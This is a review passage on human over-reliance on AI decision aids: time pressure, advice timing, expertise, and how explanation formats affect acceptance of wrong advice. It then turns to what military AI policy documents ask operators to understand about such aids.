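*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found that time pressure increased over-reliance on AI. Online workers used written rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Workers under time pressure saw a clock with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed.

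In the main experiment, with 316 workers, time pressure made people accept more of the AI's poor recommendations if they saw the advice before giving their own answer. Under time pressure, these workers were also faster than those who answered first and saw the advice afterward, and about as accurate. An earlier experiment with 159 workers, who alternated between working with and without time pressure, found no significant increase in over-reliance. Workers without an AI in that experiment cut their average time from 63 to 41 seconds under time pressure and scored about the same, so they seem to have just worked faster.

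Workers who had been under time pressure kept much of their speed after the pressure ended. If operators do the same, a crew that trains only under time pressure may rush even when it has time to check.

Designers can delay the advice until the operator has made a judgment. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit reduced performance with or without the aid when the advice came first, but only without the aid when the advice followed people's own inspection. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Delaying the advice also takes time. In the earlier alien experiment, workers under time pressure needed 56 seconds on average when the advice came afterward and 39 seconds when it came first.

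Newer work does not settle whether people rely more on AI advice when they have less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, 28 participants moved 54% of the way from their own estimate toward the AI's under time pressure, compared with 48% without it. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to give up their first answer for the AI's when they had more time. People in a hurry may stick with whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's, but this would not explain the pathology result.

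Relying more on an aid can also be the right response to time pressure. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better. But following the aid more would not help a crew whose aid has classified a friendly jet as a missile.

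### What expertise changes

An expert can often check an answer faster than a novice, and is also more likely to know the right answer when the aid is wrong. Suppose that an aid is right with probability a, that a person can tell perfectly when it is wrong, and that the person then gets the right answer with probability s. Together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a)s

Fok and Weld work through a case in which the AI is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a person who is right 80% of the time when working alone reaches 82%, and one who is right 50% of the time reaches 55%. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, they would reach 98% and 95%. Good verification would therefore bring the weaker person close to the stronger one, although the weaker person would still make more than twice as many errors.

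This fits the results for the West Point cadets and the best players in the blood-vessel study, who could do the task themselves and seldom accepted wrong advice. But professional training does not guarantee that people will overcome wrong advice. Most of the physicians who received wrong advice about chest X-rays failed to reach the right diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on cases with wrong recommendations but were less accurate on them than on the others. They may have sensed a problem without being able to fix it.

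Experts can also rely too little on advice. Swaroop and colleagues warn that experts who have already spent time on their own decision may pay less attention to advice that comes afterward. A delay that protects a novice from wrong advice could therefore lead an experienced operator to dismiss a correct warning.

Some of the variation between people may have little to do with training. In both alien experiments, workers who over-relied in the first half tended to do so in the second. An army could look for the same tendency in its operators by testing them on tracks that the aid has misclassified.

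People who know about AI may not know the task it is used for. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people who judged alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The paper calls them operators, but they only needed experience with AI or machine learning to take part, so they may never have flown a drone or defended a network.

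Each person judged 20 alerts, 14 of which the AI had classified correctly. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another could use a dashboard that showed, for example, which measurements had contributed to the answer and how changing them would alter it. A third could ask a language model questions about the same material.

| | Answer only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
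| Correct advice accepted after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Wrong advice resisted after a right first answer | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, even though people rejected wrong advice much less often. Accuracy could still rise because the AI was right on 70% of the alerts, so someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%, almost the same as the group with the conversation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without looking at the evidence. If so, the conversation made the explanation easier to read but didn't make people more likely to check the AI's answer.

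Each group had only 19 people, and the significance tests compared all three groups at once, so the difference between dashboard and conversation is uncertain. The test statistics for resisting wrong advice and for agreeing with the AI also look too large for 57 people with such varied scores. This could happen if the analysis counted each person more than once, which would overstate the significance. The study suggests that experience with AI is not enough to prevent over-reliance, but it had no comparison group without that experience.

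### What official texts ask operators to understand

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) sets US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive still requires commanders and operators to use such weapons with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

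The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is more specific about what personnel should know. In the passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, it calls on states to train personnel to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", but it does not define "sufficiently". The training is meant to help personnel make "context-informed judgments" and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

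The US directive is under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

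Knowing the rules of a rule-based aid could largely meet the Declaration's standard, provided operators can work out which friendly aircraft the rules will misclassify.

A single reliability figure for a learned classifier describes its capability but gives operators no basis for judgments that depend on context. Separate figures for each class and place come closer to the standard if operators also know the conditions under which engineers tested the aid.

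Failure patterns are probably the closest match to "limitations" in the Declaration, because an operator can use them to decide which tracks to doubt. The operator would also need to know how often the aid errs on those tracks and have a way to check them in the time available.

This knowledge may not reduce automation bias. As the lessons about a language model's errors showed, people may get better at predicting errors without giving better answers. An army that wants to know whether its crews understand an aid well enough should therefore do more than quiz them. It could give them unfamiliar tracks under realistic time limits and count how many wrong classifications they accept and how many correct missile warnings they reject.
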